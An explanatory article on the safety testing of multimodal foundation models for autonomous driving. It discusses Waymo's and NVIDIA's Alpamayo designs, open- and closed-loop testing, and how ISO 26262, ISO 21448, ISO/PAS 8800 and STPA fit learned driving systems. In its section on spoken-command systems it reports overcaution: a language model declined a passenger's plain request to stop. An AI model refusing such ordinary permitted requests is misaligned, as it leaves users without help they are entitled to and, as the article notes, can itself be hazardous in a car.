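# Testing and evaluating the safety of multimodal foundation models in autonomous driving

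## Driving systems built on foundation models and what a test must show

A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Chatbots run on such models, and self-driving cars increasingly do too. The models used for driving are multimodal, meaning they take in several kinds of data at once: camera images, text such as a navigation instruction, and sometimes radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance). A vision-language model (VLM) answers in text, while a vision-language-action model (VLA) outputs driving actions, often with a sentence or two of written reasoning. Testing these models for safety means gathering evidence about how a car that relies on one will behave on public roads.

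An ordinary street scene contains most of the difficulty of testing a driverless car. The car approaches a delivery van parked at the kerb at 40 km/h, and a pedestrian steps out from behind the van into the car's lane. What a tester can find out about the car depends a good deal on how its makers built it.

### Three designs

Most older driving systems consist of separate modules. A perception module finds and labels objects in the sensor data, a prediction module estimates where each object will move, and a planning module picks a trajectory (a path and speed for the next few seconds). Each module passes its output to the next in a form a person can read. If the car fails to stop for a pedestrian, a tester can check whether perception missed the pedestrian or planning failed to respond to the detection.

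This modular design is brittle. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), describes how hand-written interfaces cope badly with unusual scenes and how errors grow as they pass from one module to the next. If perception mistakes the pedestrian's shoulder for part of the van, the car may not brake even if prediction and planning both work perfectly. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, a blog post from the robotaxi company Waymo, dismisses the design as "modular spaghetti" that nobody can maintain at scale.

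An end-to-end system replaces the chain with one network, trained as a whole to turn sensor data into planned motion. It learns by imitating recorded human driving, or by trial and error with rewards (reinforcement learning). Developers don't have to write interfaces by hand, but they can no longer read what one stage passes to the next. If this car plans a trajectory through a pedestrian instead of braking, engineers can't tell from the trajectory alone whether the network missed the pedestrian or detected them and planned badly. Hu and colleagues call such networks black boxes and say they remain fragile in situations that are rare in the training data.

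A VLA is built around a VLM. In the survey's notation, the action at time *t* is *a*ₜ = *H*(*F*(*x*)), where *x* is all of the car's input, *F* is the VLM "backbone" and *H* is an action head that turns the backbone's internal representation into a driving action. The hope is that a backbone trained broadly on images and text will have learned things that driving recordings seldom contain, such as that couriers climb out of vans in a hurry. Action heads may write the action as text, compute numbers directly, choose among candidate trajectories, or generate a trajectory from random noise. An end-to-end VLA does all of this in one model, while a dual-system VLA uses a slow VLM to guide a faster planner that does the driving.

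### Waymo's Foundation Model

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a system that combines these ideas in two components working side by side. A sensor-fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It identifies objects and their meanings, and produces embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that carry information inside a network. A driving VLM, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini and fine-tuned on its own driving data, handles scenes that need interpretation. For example, when a vehicle is on fire, the lanes around it may be physically clear, but the VLM can supply a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route. Both components feed a "World Decoder", which predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car.

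The work is divided between the fast encoder and the VLM because VLMs are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness on their own, as Waymo says. In the delivery van example, the fast encoder therefore has to detect the pedestrian. The VLM could at best contribute something earlier, such as a hint that people were unloading.

Waymo also keeps explicit objects and road layouts alongside the embeddings, so its engineers can still check some of what passes between the parts of the system. A separate onboard validation layer verifies the trajectories the system produces.

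Waymo's large models are too big to run in the car, so the company uses them as teachers and trains smaller student models to reproduce what they do, a process called distillation. There are three teachers, all adapted from the same foundation model: a Driver, a Simulator that generates test worlds, and a Critic that grades driving. Waymo writes that distillation retains the teachers' superior performance, but its post gives no measurement of what the students lose, so a tester needs results for the student models. The shared foundation model is another concern. If it has a blind spot for half-hidden people, the Simulator might rarely generate them and the Critic might not flag the Driver's mistakes around them, and the Driver would then pass. Waymo reasonably presents the Critic as a guard against a Driver that is "grading its own homework", but a Critic adapted from the same foundation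 model as the Driver is less independent than one that isn't.

### NVIDIA's Alpamayo

Alpamayo is a family of VLAs from NVIDIA, which publishes the model weights, so outsiders can run them. According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the technical paper on the first model, the model receives images from several cameras and the car's recent motion, writes a reason, and then produces a trajectory. Each step depends on everything before it. The backbone, Cosmos-Reason, writes the reason. A smaller network, the "action expert", starts from random noise and refines it into the trajectory.

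The plan consists of 64 pairs of numbers, one pair for every tenth of a second: an acceleration *a* and a curvature *κ* (how sharply the car turns). A simple model of vehicle motion converts them into speed *v* and heading *θ*, step by step:

*v*ᵢ₊₁ = *v*ᵢ + *a*ᵢΔ*T*

*θ*ᵢ₊₁ = *θ*ᵢ + *κ*ᵢ*v*ᵢΔ*T* + ½*κ*ᵢ*a*ᵢΔ*T*²

with Δ*T* = 0.1 s. Positions follow from speed and heading. NVIDIA chose this form because recorded positions are noisy and training on them directly worked less well. For the van, a good output would be a reason along the lines of "yield to the pedestrian entering from behind the parked van", followed by a run of strongly negative accelerations. At 40 km/h (11.1 m/s) and a braking rate of 7 m/s², the planned speed reaches zero at about the sixteenth of the 64 points.

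NVIDIA's researchers found flawed reasoning traces in earlier driving datasets. Some were vague ("please be cautious"), some cited sunny weather, and one explained driving straight on when the navigation command was to turn left. For NVIDIA's own dataset, annotators pick a driving decision from a closed list and may cite only evidence that was visible before the decision. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for good reasoning and for agreement between its reasoning and its actions. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that this raised agreement by 37% and reasoning quality, as graded by another AI model, by 45%.

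The models now come in large and small sizes. Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters, and NVIDIA released its weights on 4 August 2026. NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, an overview page from the same month, describes the Alpamayo models of that time as teachers that run in the cloud and that developers distil into smaller models. The newest release, Alpamayo 2 Edge, has 2 billion parameters and is small enough to run in the car. Briski (2026) announced it on 21 October in *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe's Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries*, and NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) gave the technical details in November. On NVIDIA's in-car computer, Edge takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to turn camera pixels into a trajectory, during which a car at 40 km/h travels about two metres.

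Edge also writes a reason only when needed, to save computation in routine driving. This is sensible, but it makes testing harder. The approach to a parked van is routine until the situation changes, and if the model wrote nothing during the approach, a tester has no text to inspect.

### Who is driving, and where

How serious it is when a driving system misses a pedestrian depends on whether a person is supposed to be watching the road. The usual scale for driving automation comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It runs from Level 0 to Level 5, and three of those levels matter here.

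- **Level 2:** the feature steers and controls speed together, while the driver monitors the road and must intervene immediately, in the wording of EVKX's *SAE Levels of Driving Automation*, a web guide to the scale.
- **Level 3:** the system performs the whole driving task, but a "fallback-ready user" has to take over if something fails or the car leaves the conditions it can handle.
- **Level 4:** the system also handles that fallback, by bringing the car to a "minimal risk condition" such as a safe stop.

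At Level 3 and above, the system is called an automated driving system (ADS), and avoiding crashes is part of its task. With the van, a takeover request would be useless because the whole event lasts only a second or two. A level applies to the feature engaged at the moment, so one car can be at Level 2 on one street and Level 4 on the next. Automatic emergency braking falls outside the scale because it acts only briefly. A level describes the role the designers intended for the system. SAE International says explicitly that it does not describe actual performance, so "Level 4" on a brochure is no evidence that the car will stop.

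Every feature also has an operational design domain (ODD), which Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* explains as when and where the feature is meant to function. For example, an ODD might be city streets at up to 50 km/h without snow. Safety claims hold only within the ODD. But an ODD specifies conditions and little about the events that can occur under them. Our example of a parked van with a person behind it could occur within almost any urban ODD.

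### Open loop and closed loop

Testers can run a model through the van scene in two ways. In an open-loop test, they play the model a recording and compare its planned trajectory with what the recorded driver did. The model's output doesn't affect the scene. Waymo likens this to stepping into a video replay, where the traffic moves but doesn't react to you. In a closed-loop test, a simulator carries out the model's action, renders what the cameras would see next, and runs the model again on the new images. In NVIDIA's example of a lane change, the car in the next lane keeps to its recorded path in an open-loop replay, but a closed-loop simulator with reactive traffic can make it respond.

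Suppose the recorded driver braked early for the pedestrian, and the model, shown the same frames, plans to brake a little too gently. In the open-loop test, the next frame still comes from the recorded car, which slowed down in time, so the model's small errors never add up and it cannot hit anyone. In closed loop, the extra speed carries over to the next frame, and the car may hit the pedestrian.

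The two methods can also rank models differently. On 1,434 difficult recorded samples, NVIDIA measured an average trajectory error of 0.911 m for Alpamayo 2 Super and 0.916 m for the smaller Alpamayo 1.5 Nano, scoring each model on the best of six attempts. The difference of half a centimetre is negligible. In closed loop, on 913 reconstructed scenes, the larger model scored 1.50 ± 0.13 and the smaller 1.37 ± 0.10 (higher is better). This gap looks bigger, but the margins overlap. The best-of-six measure is also limited because a car on the road drives only one trajectory and can't choose the best afterwards.

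### Why these systems are hard to test

The most basic problem is that nobody can list all the possible inputs. If just ten features of the van scene (such as the pedestrian's height, speed and clothing, the gap to the van, the light and the rain) each had ten possible values, there would be ten billion combinations. A simulator running one per second would need more than 300 years to run them all. Real camera images vary far more finely than these ten values allow. Driving on the road can't find every edge case either, as Waymo concedes.

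A mathematical proof can cover a whole range of inputs at once, which would avoid the need to sample them. Formal verification of end-to-end driving systems is still at an early stage. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) says that verifying these systems against the disturbances a vehicle actually meets is "largely unexplored", and that the bottleneck is describing those disturbances mathematically. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, finds that benchmark scores still dominate the public evidence for safety.

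Testers also need to know what counts as correct. Engineers normally test a component against a written requirement, but the requirements for these driving systems are scattered across regulations, incident reports and "implicit human expectations", as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) puts it. "Slow down where someone might step out" is a good rule for a human learner, but it doesn't specify how much to slow down. The problem is worse inside the network. *Fighting AI with AI* (2025) describes a mismatch between requirements in human language and the low-level representations in a neural network. Nobody has written down what the embedding should contain when only half of a pedestrian is visible, so engineers have no requirement to test that part against.

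Outputs can also differ from run to run. NVIDIA's sample code for Alpamayo 2 Super samples words at a "temperature" of 0.6, which makes the choice of each word partly random, and the action expert starts from noise. Fixing the random seed helps a lot in open-loop tests. *SUV* (2026), a paper on a driving model that also generates video, reports identical scores to two decimal places across six repeats of two recorded-drive benchmarks. Closed-loop runs are harder to reproduce. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) traces differing outcomes from identical test inputs to causes such as fluctuating computing time and communication delays, which a seed does not control.

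How much variation is tolerable depends on the task. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) reports that a system for interpreting the inside of a car was over 90% consistent on repeated identical inputs, and reasonably calls this limited variability. A disagreement rate near one in ten would be alarming for a decision to brake. A small number of repeated runs can also miss rare failures. A model that hits a pedestrian in one run out of a hundred will pass ten runs in a row about nine times out of ten.

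Retraining a driving model makes earlier test results less reliable. Waymo describes a continuous cycle in which the Critic flags poor driving, engineers turn it into new training data, and an improved Driver is released after simulation and a safety review. In a modular program, an engineer can often work out which functions a change affects, but in a large network the same weights contribute to many behaviours. Training that improves how the system handles roadworks may therefore change how it brakes for vans, and only a new test will reveal this. Compressing a model to fit the car's hardware raises the same problem. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) links aggressive compression to lower robustness, mainly against deliberate attacks.

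The reason a model writes for braking may not be what caused the car to brake, so a tester can't simply rely on reading it. Alpamayo's trajectory depends on both the written reason and the images, so the action expert could respond directly to a pedestrian in the images without using the text. Training that rewards agreement between the reason and the action makes them match without showing whether the reason controls the driving, which only intervention experiments can settle. A model can also describe a scene well but choose the wrong action, or the reverse. In a case study with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, *DriveAction* (2025) reports that the model answered questions about the scene well but then chose the wrong action in questions about driving efficiently. In navigation questions, it did worse on the scene but still mostly chose the correct action.

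### What a tester would have to show about the van

If the car needs 0.19 seconds to produce a new trajectory and then brakes at 7 m/s², it stops from 40 km/h in about 11 metres. If the pedestrian appears 8 metres ahead, the car hits them at roughly 23 km/h, even though every component worked correctly. From 30 km/h, the same car stops in about 6.5 metres. The outcome therefore depends on what the car does before the pedestrian appears, and a test that begins at that moment would miss it. The tester has to show that the car slows for the van, or moves out from it, while no pedestrian is visible.

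The tester also has to show that this holds for a child as well as an adult, in rain and low sun, and over enough repeated runs to expose a rare failure. The evidence has to come from the software version that will be on the road, in a test where braking late has consequences. It should rule out lucky passes, such as a car that slowed only because the vehicle in front did. Estimating risk from these results also requires knowing how often people step out from behind vans in the ODD. The van is only one of many situations, so the tester must also explain why the untested ones should turn out no worse.

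## What ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 require

ISO 26262 deals with failures. It would apply if the car hit the pedestrian who steps out from behind the van because a memory chip failed and the brake command never left the computer. ISO 21448 deals with systems that cause harm although nothing is broken, as when the model does not recognise a pedestrian half hidden by the van. A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, adds guidance for parts that use AI. All three come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, and are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. They describe analyses that a developer has to carry out and evidence it has to produce, but none of them contains a driving test that a car can pass or fail.

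### ISO 26262: from a hazard to a line of code

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, the avoidance of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) requires engineers to first define the "item" (a vehicle function such as braking or steering), then carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), and then write a concept for keeping the item safe.

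In the HARA, engineers pair each possible malfunction with the driving situations in which it could hurt someone. They rate each pair for severity, exposure and controllability (Abbaspour, Mahadevan et al., 2026, *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*). Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive). Exposure runs from E1 to E4 and measures how likely the car is to be in that situation. Controllability runs from C0 to C3, where C3 means that people can barely prevent the harm, if at all.

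The three ratings together give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), a grade from A to D for how rigorously developers must work to prevent the malfunction. Below A comes "QM", for quality management, which means that a company's ordinary quality controls are enough. For hazards with severity S3, the grades are:

| Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | QM | QM | A |
| E2 | QM | A | B |
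| E3 | A | B | C |
| E4 | B | C | D |

The grades for lower severities follow the same pattern. As long as no rating is zero, you can add up the three numbers: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything less gives QM.

A driverless car's computer might fail to send the brake command as a pedestrian steps out. A collision at 40 km/h can kill, so severity is S3. Nobody in the car is driving and the pedestrian has a second at most to jump back, so controllability is C3. If engineers rate the situation's probability as medium, exposure is E3 and the result is ASIL C.

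Exposure is the rating most open to argument because it depends on how the situation is described. People seldom step out from behind vans, but a robotaxi in a city centre passes parked vans all day. An engineer who rates the broader situation of passing parked vans would choose E4, which gives ASIL D for the same malfunction.

The ASIL then attaches to a safety goal, such as "the car shall brake in time for a person in its path". Engineers break the goal down into requirements for the whole system, then for its hardware and software, and then for single components. They also record the links, so that an assessor can trace any component's requirements back to the goal, or trace the goal down to the components. The goals and top-level requirements can be fairly few. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount et al., 2018) follows the opening phase of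 ISO 26262 for a generic system that keeps a car in its lane. NHTSA (2018), the US road safety agency that published the study, lists 5 safety goals and 47 functional safety requirements.

### Where a foundation model strains ISO 26262

In a modular car, the tree of safety requirements extends down to individual components. It might require the pedestrian detector to report any person in the lane within a tenth of a second, which a tester can check. In an end-to-end model such as Alpamayo, engineers can write requirements only for the camera images that go in and the trajectory that comes out. Nobody has assigned any of the network's billions of parameters to pedestrian detection, so engineers can't trace such a requirement into the network, where most of the driving is computed.

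*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) pointed out that engineers cannot fully specify some functions and recommended separate safety requirements for them. It also recommended that ISO 26262 allow machine learning only at the component level, which would have ruled out end-to-end driving.

Structural code coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. When engineers test a software unit under ISO 26262, they measure which statements and branches their tests have run and, most importantly at ASIL D, whether the tests show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. This works well for handwritten rules. If a program contains the line "if a person is in the lane, brake", full branch coverage requires at least one test with a person and one without. But a neural network performs almost the same multiplications for every image. One picture of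 an empty road can run nearly all of the code, so a tester could report close to 100% coverage without ever showing the model a pedestrian. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) explains that ISO 26262 was written on the assumption that people create software by programming. A foundation model's behavior depends mostly on its learned weights, which code coverage does not measure.

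ISO 26262 also relies on a well-defined item that changes in a controlled way. Its part on supporting processes requires configuration management and change management, so that engineers know which version they tested and what each change affects. The item has become harder to define. *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2025), a presentation by the British engineering firm HORIBA MIRA, notes that the standard was developed around separate systems such as brakes and steering, while newer vehicles run many functions on central computers. With a VLA, one network may read signs, predict pedestrians and choose the steering, and engineers cannot tell from a record of the changed weights which of these behaviours retraining has altered.

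Despite these difficulties, ISO 26262 still covers ordinary failures in such a car's cameras, power supply, computer and brakes. Its more basic limit is that, as Part 3 states, it does not address "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does its job when it works as designed. If a model runs as designed and drives into a half-hidden pedestrian, the standard does not treat that as a malfunction.

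### ISO 21448: harm without a fault

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), requires developers to show that a system's intended functionality is safe. It notes that ISO 26262 "assumes that the intended functionality is safe", and it names machine learning as an area where the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is especially relevant.

In ISO 21448, a functional insufficiency is a limit in the specification or in performance that can lead to hazardous behaviour when a triggering condition on the road activates it. In an example from ISO (2022), an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The insufficiency is the system's poor accuracy, and the triggering condition is the circumstance that made the sign look like a vehicle.

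Both kinds of insufficiency can occur in the van example. A model that is bad at recognising partly hidden people has a performance insufficiency, which a dark coat against a dark van might trigger. The car that passes the van at 40 km/h, recognises the pedestrian at once and still cannot stop within 8 metres has an insufficiency of specification. Its perception and brakes are fine, but nobody specified that it should slow down where a person might be out of sight. Better pedestrian recognition would not fix this.

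ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. *What is SOTIF*, a guide from the simulation company Ansys, describes the aim as shrinking the group of unknown hazardous scenarios, mostly by turning unknown scenarios into known ones.

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | An adult steps out in daylight, and tests show that the car stops | A child steps out at dusk, and tests show that the car brakes late |
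| **Unknown** | Cases nobody has considered that the car would handle | Cases nobody has considered in which the car would hurt someone |

The work goes in a loop. Engineers specify the function, identify hazards and look for insufficiencies and the conditions that could trigger them. When they find a hazardous scenario, they can improve the system, restrict what it may do, or hand control to a person. The van, for example, could be limited to 30 km/h beside parked vehicles. The engineers then retest the known scenarios and keep searching for unknown ones, for instance through long drives and simulation. The search continues after release, because the standard also covers field monitoring.

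Since the search can never be complete, developers need a rule for when to stop. This is the acceptance criterion, for example no more than one accident in a certain number of kilometres. A validation target makes the criterion testable, for example by requiring a certain number of hours of driving without hazardous behaviour. ISO's examples use the letters X and Y for these numbers, which the developer has to choose and justify.

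Abbaspour and colleagues list several principles for doing so. One requires a new system to be at least as good overall as what it replaces, and another requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. A car that hits slightly fewer pedestrians than human drivers do would satisfy the first, but it could fail the second if its maker had declined to add a cheap speed limit beside parked vans.

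### Where a foundation model strains ISO 21448

ISO 21448 suits learned systems much better than ISO 26262 does, because it doesn't assume that correct code behaves safely. It is still difficult to apply to a VLM because the input space is so large. Engineers can use the physics of radar to predict likely triggering conditions, such as a metal sign. A VLM may also react to the lettering on a van, a picture of a person in an advertisement on the van's side, or the wording of an instruction. Nobody can say what kinds of things might trigger a VLM, so it is hard to search for triggering conditions systematically.

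Language instructions further increase the number of situations a HARA must cover. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) reports a HARA for SimLingo, a research VLA that takes spoken-style instructions. An instruction to reverse is harmless in an empty street but can be fatal if someone is standing behind the car. The paper therefore lists nine operational scenarios, including overtaking, reversing and waiting at an intersection, and examines what dangerous instructions could do in each. It also includes "safe events", in which the car should obey, because a car that refused every instruction could not complete its trip.

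This is a sensible extension of HARA, but nine manoeuvres are a very coarse summary of everything a passenger could say, and the resulting safety argument applies to a simulated car with one camera. The scheme organises the problem of open-ended instructions, but separate evidence is needed to show that SimLingo rejects the dangerous ones.

ISO 21448 has separate clauses for verifying sensing, planning algorithms and actuation. This division is hard to apply to an end-to-end network, which has no point where sensing ends and planning begins. Waymo's design fits these clauses at least partly because it keeps explicit objects alongside its embeddings. For a pure end-to-end system, testers have to rely mostly on the clause on verifying the integrated system, which means running whole-vehicle tests that seldom reveal why something went wrong.

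### ISO/PAS 8800: requirements for data and models

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. A PAS, or publicly available specification, can be issued faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI but leaves the hazard analysis to them. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) studies a neural network that estimates a battery's charge. It applies ISO/PAS 8800 to the AI system and the trained model, and ISO 26262 to the vehicle function as a whole and any conventional code that prepares the model's inputs.

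In the lifecycle that ISO/PAS 8800 describes, developers derive safety requirements for the AI system, choose an architecture, collect data, train the model, verify and validate it, analyse its errors and monitor it on the road. If the model can't meet a requirement, they go back and change something, such as the data or the conditions in which the car may drive. A modified model needs new approval before it returns to service.

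Abbaspour and colleagues work through the requirements for one component, a detector that determines whether a car is on a road where its driver may let go of the wheel. They turn a general requirement to use diverse sensors into measurable ones. The detector must be right at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours, and its accuracy may vary by at most 2% between cities, suburbs and countryside. It must also compute a confidence score at least five times a second. If the score drops below 0.80, the system must request a safe state within 100 milliseconds.

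The example shows that these numbers need care. Five scores a second add up to 180,000 in ten hours. If each counts as a classification, 99% accuracy would permit 1,800 errors in that time, whereas the same requirement allows just one. The paper presents the list only as a proof of concept, but a real project could easily quote the 99% and overlook the far stricter limit.

ISO/PAS 8800 requires two-way links between each AI safety requirement and the dataset requirements that support it. For example, if the model must recognise children who emerge from behind vans in the rain, the dataset needs enough examples of that situation. The dataset also has its own lifecycle, which includes design, verification, validation, maintenance and a safety analysis to find gaps.

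This part of the document is the hardest to apply to foundation models. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, a 2026 paper from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover (Feakins, Habli et al.), distinguishes "upstream" work by the developer of a general-purpose model from "downstream" work by the company that puts it in a vehicle. The downstream company doesn't control the pretraining data or the developer's training decisions. It can document every driving clip it used for fine-tuning and still know little about what the model had learned before that.

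NVIDIA builds its own backbone, and Waymo adapts a model from Google, its sister company, so both can presumably learn more about pretraining than a carmaker that downloads another company's weights. But even full access would not create the links that ISO/PAS 8800 describes. Developers gather pretraining data for breadth, without a list of driving requirements, so there is little basis for linking a given web page to a requirement such as stopping for children. The realistic option is to treat the pretrained model as a component of unknown quality and test the resulting driving model more thoroughly.

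The guidance on deriving requirements has a smaller mismatch with models like Alpamayo. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) gives its detailed method for supervised learning, in which each training example has a correct answer. These models also learn through reinforcement learning, where a badly chosen reward can cause a safety problem that inspecting labels would not reveal.

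The assurance argument brings all of this together into a structured case that the AI system is safe enough for its use. A claim such as "the model slows down for places where people may be hidden" rests on narrower claims, each supported by evidence from data analysis, tests or monitoring. Developers must re-examine the argument periodically while the cars are on the road. ISO says it relies on this kind of argument because AI has so many uses and changes so fast that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" for reaching an acceptable risk.

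### STPA: looking for unsafe commands

All three standards depend on someone identifying the hazards. Many engineers do this with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. STPA treats safety as a control problem, so it can identify accidents in which every component works, while traditional methods mostly cover component failures.

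The analysis starts with the losses to avoid, such as a pedestrian's death, and the hazardous states that can lead to them. The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of the commands and feedback that pass between the people and components in the system. For a robotaxi, the diagram includes the driving model, the brakes, the sensors, any remote operators and the passenger who gives instructions.

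Next, the analyst considers how each command could be unsafe. At the van, the car might not brake although a pedestrian is in the lane, or it might brake hard for no reason with a lorry close behind. It might also brake too late, or release the brake before the pedestrian has cleared the lane. For each of these unsafe control actions, the analyst writes a constraint ("the car must keep braking until the lane is clear") and looks for scenarios that would break it. For example, the car could release the brake too early because the pedestrian disappears behind its bonnet and the model has no memory of them.

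STPA is attractive for foundation models because the analyst can treat the network as one controller without understanding its internals. The draft of ISO 21448 (ISO, 2021) included an annex on using STPA for automated vehicles, and ISO/PAS 8800 contains a worked example. STPA can also be combined with HARA. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) does this by pairing every driving context with every unsafe control action and assigning hazards, losses and risk measures to each pair.

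Engineers can use STPA to establish that braking late is dangerous and to identify possible causes, but not to estimate how often a particular network will brake late. The constraints it produces are best understood as a list of things to test.

### Three attempts to apply the standards

Few published studies have so far tried to apply these standards to AI in cars. Three recent ones use safety arguments, HARA, and older methods that trace component failures, but none carries out a full STPA.

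#### Language models that take spoken commands

In their June 2026 appraisal, Feakins and colleagues examined Talk2Drive, an open-source system in which a language model turns a passenger's spoken request into a command for the car. They wrote a safety argument about one hazard, delayed steering, and divided it into two possible causes. Steering might be late because the model is slow, which they placed under ISO 21448, or because the model's behaviour doesn't match what people want, which ISO/PAS 8800 treats as "value alignment". They then ran 30 spoken commands through each of four language models to see whether the evidence would support the argument.

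The fastest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, took 1.8 seconds on average from speech to command, during which a car at 40 km/h travels 20 metres. Gemini 3 Flash Preview once took 105 seconds, in which a car at that speed travels more than a kilometre. When a passenger said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with the request. In another run, the speech recogniser returned nothing for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and Claude Opus 4.5 still issued a command to change lanes to the left.

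The latency results are specific to this setup, which used general-purpose models in remote data centres and took more than a second for speech recognition alone. The paper's conclusion that models which reason step by step are entirely unsuitable for cars is too broad. Alpamayo 2 Edge, which NVIDIA announced four months later, can write out a reason and produces a trajectory in under 0.2 seconds on the car's own computer.

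The paper also compares each model's choices with those of a simple keyword rule and reports 57% to 70% agreement. It acknowledges that this comparison reveals little. For "Please speed up", the keyword rule chooses a lane change to the left, so a model could agree with the rule by making the same mistake.

Their finding on value alignment is better supported. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the subject in a few short sections, which suggest measures such as adversarial testing, an ethical framework and writing down the intended values. In practice, writing down the values often means giving the model a text prompt about how to behave, which nobody has shown to be dependable in a safety-critical system. If a passenger in a hurry tells the car to pass the van faster, the standard gives no criterion for how firmly the car should refuse. The refusal to stop illustrates the opposite danger, since chatbot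 developers train models to decline some requests for safety, and in a car declining a request can itself be hazardous.

#### A component that nobody rated as safety-critical

Abbaspour and colleagues argued in February 2026 for analysing a component under all the standards together. Their example is a Level 2 car with hands-off driving. On an ordinary road near a motorway, the car's AI mistakes the road for the motorway, and the car prompts the driver to let go of the wheel. They rate this hazard S2, E2 and C2 in the HARA, which gives QM, and add that the driver remains responsible anyway. Under ISO 26262, the component therefore needs no special safety work.

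The same event again receives S2 and C2 in the SOTIF analysis, but this first screening does not use exposure. Any hazard with severity and controllability above zero needs a further assessment of the remaining risk. This event therefore needs one, even though its rarity helped lower the HARA result to QM.

The example is convincing about procedure, but it doesn't show how dangerous the detector is, because it starts from the assumption that the remaining risk is too high. The procedure applies quite directly to foundation models. In a car like Waymo's, where a VLM gives hints to a faster system, engineers might rate the VLM as QM because another system does the braking. But a wrong hint can still kill someone if the car relies on it to slow down before reaching the van.

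#### HySAFE-AI

*HySAFE-AI* (Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues, 2025), from a team at NVIDIA, adapts two classic safety methods to analyse the inside of the network. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) lists how each component can fail and what happens next, while fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to the combinations of causes behind it. The paper gives three reasons why both methods are hard to apply to foundation models. The methods assume that failures are clear-cut, but a network's internal representations drift gradually. They also require traceable causes, which are hard to isolate when millions of parameters interact. Finally, they assume stable behaviour, whereas a model's behaviour depends on its recent inputs.

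The team's answer was to divide an end-to-end system into blocks, such as the encoder, the part that removes noise and the trajectory planner, and to list failures that are typical of AI for each block. Every failure gets scores from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection. Their product is the risk priority number. An example is a network that engineers have compressed to lower numerical precision and that now perceives pedestrians who aren't there:

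9 × 7 × 4 = 252

After the team adds a monitor for uncertain outputs, the detection score falls from 4 to 1 and the total falls to 63.

The list of failures is useful, and safety engineers can work with it because it keeps the format they know. The numbers are much less trustworthy because they come from expert judgement about a reference design assembled on paper from two published models. In all eight rows of the table, the entire improvement comes from lowering the detection score to 1, the best possible, and no experiment shows that the monitors would detect so much. The table also lowers the detection score to 1 for fresh training data, although this would presumably make failures rarer and do little to make them easier to detect. Multiplying the scores also produces a strange ranking, in which corrupted training data comes last, with 80, despite having the maximum severity of 10.

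The analysis is also incomplete, as its authors note. It has rows for pedestrians the model hallucinates and for new kinds of road user such as e-scooters, but none for an ordinary pedestrian the model misses behind a van. An FMEA contains only the failures its authors thought of, so testers can't treat it as a complete list.

### Are the standards open enough?

Defenders of the standards can fairly reply to much of this criticism that the standards deliberately leave the choice of method open. ISO describes the 26262 series as a framework that companies fit into their own way of working, and HORIBA MIRA stresses that it specifies what engineers need to do and not necessarily how. On this view, a developer who can't use code coverage may justify another measure, and one who can't trace requirements into a network may trace them to its inputs and outputs and test more thoroughly there. ISO/PAS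 8800 helps with both, since it includes an analysis of the gaps between ISO 26262 and machine learning and an annex on how to identify software units within a neural network.

The reply is right about ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 but weaker for ISO 26262. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* found that the edition then in force mandated many specific software techniques, and called for the standard to describe the purpose of each technique instead. The 2018 edition puts more weight on objectives, but a team that departs from the customary techniques still has to persuade an assessor, and HORIBA MIRA reports that "tick box" attitudes persist in the industry.

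A bigger weakness is that freedom to choose a method only helps if a suitable method exists. Nobody has an accepted way to show that a pretraining dataset is adequate for driving, or that retraining left the car's behaviour around vans unchanged. Two companies could follow the same standards, fill these gaps with very different evidence, and both claim conformity. Because the standards are this open, a car built on a foundation model could comply, but an outsider would learn rather little from its compliance until they had read the assurance argument and checked the tests behind it.

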